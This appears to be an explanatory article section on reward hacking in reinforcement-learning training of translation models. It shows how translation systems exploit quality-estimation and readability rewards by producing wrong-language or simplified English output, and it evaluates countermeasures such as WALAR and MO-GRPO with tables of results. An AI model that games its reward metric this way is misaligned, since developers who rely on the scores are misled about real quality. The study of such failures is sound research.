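The repetition affected every output in preliminary experiments with a model of half a billion parameters, but it didn't occur in models with 8 billion. The main problem in the larger LLaMAX model was output in the wrong language. The share of wrong-language outputs rose from 7.67% before training to 92.43% after training with the QE reward alone, and the KL penalty didn't prevent this.

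### A language check and a word-matching score

Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, adds two terms to the QE reward. A language detector first checks the output. If it finds the wrong language, the reward is −25. Otherwise, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{QE}} + 20 \times \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The second term measures how well the words of the source and the translation correspond. A multilingual model represents each word in context as a vector, and the method pairs words with similar vectors. $P$ is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, so additions lower it. $R$ is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the source, so omissions lower it.

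"Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" has five words that correspond to the five German words, so $P$ and $R$ are both 1 and the term adds 20 points. If the system adds a five-word flood warning with no counterpart in the source, $P$ falls to 0.5 and the term adds only 13.3 points. The invented warning would raise the total reward only if MetricX scored the translation more than 6.7 points higher with it.

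Copying words from the source would also produce perfect matches. Before matching, WALAR therefore uses a second tool to detect and remove passages in another language, which the check on the whole output might miss.

The table shows how each term affected LLaMAX. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on word fragments so that it works across languages. The xCOMET scores use references and give output in the wrong language the worst possible score. Both scores are averages for translation out of seven languages.

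| Training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| QE only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| QE and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| QE, language check and word matching | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| References | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The language check solved most of the language problem, but the same detector, GlotLID, was used for both the reward and the final count. The test would therefore have missed any errors that GlotLID missed during training.

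Word matching brought the average length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU by almost 6 points, but it slightly lowered xCOMET. Liu and colleagues trusted spBLEU more because xCOMET resembles the metric used as the reward. Their choice is reasonable because COMET scores had not revealed the earlier collapse, but it leaves overlap with references and length as the main evidence for word matching. An average length can also look right if additions in some translations balance omissions in others.

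People compared the fully trained system with the starting model in two translation directions. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained system in 42% of cases, found no difference in 34%, and preferred the starting model in the remaining 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. This is good evidence that the complete method improved translation in these languages, but it doesn't show how much word matching contributed, because people didn't rate the version without it.

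The tests also don't show whether WALAR would stop the small model from writing each translation twice. In the published formula, a source word can pair with words in both copies, so the repetition might not lower the word-matching score.

### When readability outweighs translation

A system can also exploit a combination of rewards if one is easier to raise than the others. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained systems to produce accurate and readable translations, using BLEURT to measure accuracy and a second program to measure readability. In English–Japanese translation, one system learned to raise its readability score by writing simple English. BLEURT gave these outputs lower scores, but the gain in readability was larger.

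The cause lies in how GRPO combines the rewards. It adds them first, then compares the totals within the group. A reward that varies widely therefore has more influence than one that varies little. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the correlation between the first reward and the weight in the update is

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}.$$

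With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 for the first reward and 0.98 for the second, so the first has little effect on training.

MO-GRPO standardises each reward $R_i$ within the group before adding them:

$$A = \sum_i \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_i)}$$

Both correlations are then 0.71. The next table applies the two methods to a group of three outputs. The first two rows use scores from examples in the paper, and the third is made up.

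| Output for a Japanese task | BLEURT | Readability | Weight with GRPO | Weight with MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple English | 0.57 | 0.99 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| Difficult Japanese | 0.69 | 0.40 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Plain Japanese | 0.67 | 0.70 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

GRPO strongly reinforces the English output. MO-GRPO reinforces the plain Japanese translation instead, but it still discourages English slightly less than it discourages difficult Japanese. Standardising the two rewards balances them but adds no information about which language is correct.

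Ichihara and colleagues compared this method, in English–Chinese translation, with a simple penalty that gave a very bad readability score to any output a detector identified as non-Chinese. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge how often the trained system's translations were better than the starting model's.

| Method | Non-Chinese, no penalty | Preferred, no penalty | Non-Chinese, with penalty | Preferred, with penalty |
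|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Without the penalty, only the system trained with standardising succeeded. With the penalty, ordinary GRPO did almost as well as MO-GRPO. The remaining difference in non-Chinese output was about five of the 851 test sentences. The penalty was better at keeping the output in Chinese, but it required the developers to know about the problem. MO-GRPO reduced the problem without any rule about language.

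Standardising the rewards gives each one equal influence, even if one is much less reliable than the others. If all the translations in a group are equally accurate, standardising magnifies tiny and possibly meaningless differences in BLEURT. It also has nothing to balance when there is only one reward, so it wouldn't have stopped the collapse in Liu and colleagues' QE-only run. Ichihara and colleagues list the equal weighting and the lack of human raters among their study's limitations.

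A fixed scale for each reward, calculated before training, also prevented the readability problem in one comparison. Putting the rewards on similar scales therefore seems to be the important step, whether or not the method recalculates the scales for each group.

### Correct translations that the patches penalise

These patches work well against the errors they target, but each also lowers the reward for some good translations. The length rule is probably the strictest. He et al. chose a range that covers the most frequent half of the length ratios in their parallel data. If this means half of the sentence pairs, the rule would exclude the other half of the translations that the starting model had learned from. The system can usually choose another of its eight samples, but it may have to skip the best one.

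The English–Chinese results are consistent with such a drawback. BLEURT scores were 0.1 to 1.0 points lower with the rules than without them in all six comparisons, which covered two starting models and three QE rewards. The differences are small, and the systems learned four translation directions at once, so a change in one direction may have affected another. Testing each rule separately with a wider range of lengths would show whether the length limit was responsible.

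Language checks are easier to justify, because a translation into the wrong language is nearly always useless, but a poor detector can distort the reward. In WALAR, a perfect translation into the right language could earn 20 points, but earns −25 if the detector misidentifies its language. He and colleagues warn that detectors are unreliable for languages with very little data, the same languages that most need training without references. A detector may also be too coarse. One that recognises only "Arabic" would have accepted the Modern Standard Arabic translations that WMT's annotators rejected because the task called for Egyptian Arabic.

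Word matching favours literal translation. The German idiom "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" means "It's all Greek to me", but word for word it is "I only understand train station". If only "Ich" and "me" match in the correct translation, it gets about 4 of the 20 points, while the literal version gets nearly all of them. MetricX would have to score the correct translation about 15 points higher to make up the difference. Word matching can also miss a mistranslated word. If the word vectors for "heftiges" (heavy) and "light" are similar enough in context to form a pair, "light thunderstorm" loses no points.

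Liu and colleagues found signs of this trade-off when they varied the weight of the word-matching term. Most of the spBLEU gain came from raising the weight from 0 to 5, which increased the score from 12.88 to 18.32. Raising it further to 20 brought spBLEU to 19.71. At 25, spBLEU fell to 16.66, and xCOMET and MetricX were at their lowest.

The patches block errors that developers have already identified and can detect with a simple program, but they don't make the estimator better at judging translations. A translation that contains an invented detail but has a normal length and is in the right language passes the rules of He and colleagues, who acknowledge that such hallucinations remain a problem. Retraining the estimator on the policy's own output, as in RIVAL, can address errors that nobody has described in advance, but it requires new examples of better translations.

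### Why BLEU is harder to exploit

BLEU has the opposite weakness to most of these estimators. It gives low scores to many good translations, but a high score requires many of the same word sequences as one reference translation, so the same hotel review cannot score well as the translation of hundreds of unrelated sentences. Text in the wrong language may match a few names and numbers but little else, which is why copying the German source scored so low in Amazon's competition.

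The experiments by Yan and colleagues allow a direct comparison of rewards. The table shows how three metrics changed for English–German by the time each reward peaked. COMET can fall by more than 100% because its scores can be negative.

| Reward | Change in BLEU | Change in BLEURT | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
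| BLEURT | −100% | +15.0% | −435% |

Training on BLEU did no damage, but the gain in BLEU was below 1% in all six directions, probably because the researchers had already chosen the starting models for their high BLEU scores. The comparison therefore does not show that training on BLEU was useful. In a new domain, where there was more to learn, rewards based on overlap with references had produced gains of several BLEU points.

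The lower BLEU score after training on COMET is harder to interpret. It could reflect good translations that are worded differently from the reference, or errors that COMET doesn't detect. BLEU can't distinguish between the two, as the candle example showed.

How much a metric's score depends on references therefore matters more than whether it uses them. BLEURT and COMET both had references, yet BLEURT scored the hotel text highly and COMET failed to detect the wrong-language output. Overlap scores revealed both failures, with BLEU falling to zero in one case and chrF falling by almost half in the other.

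WALAR's reward didn't use references, but Liu and colleagues used spBLEU, which measures overlap with references, to select the translation directions for training and to set the weight of the word-matching term. The MetricX score was best at a weight of 0, and the xCOMET score was higher there than at the chosen weight of 20, so without references the researchers would have had little reason to add word matching.
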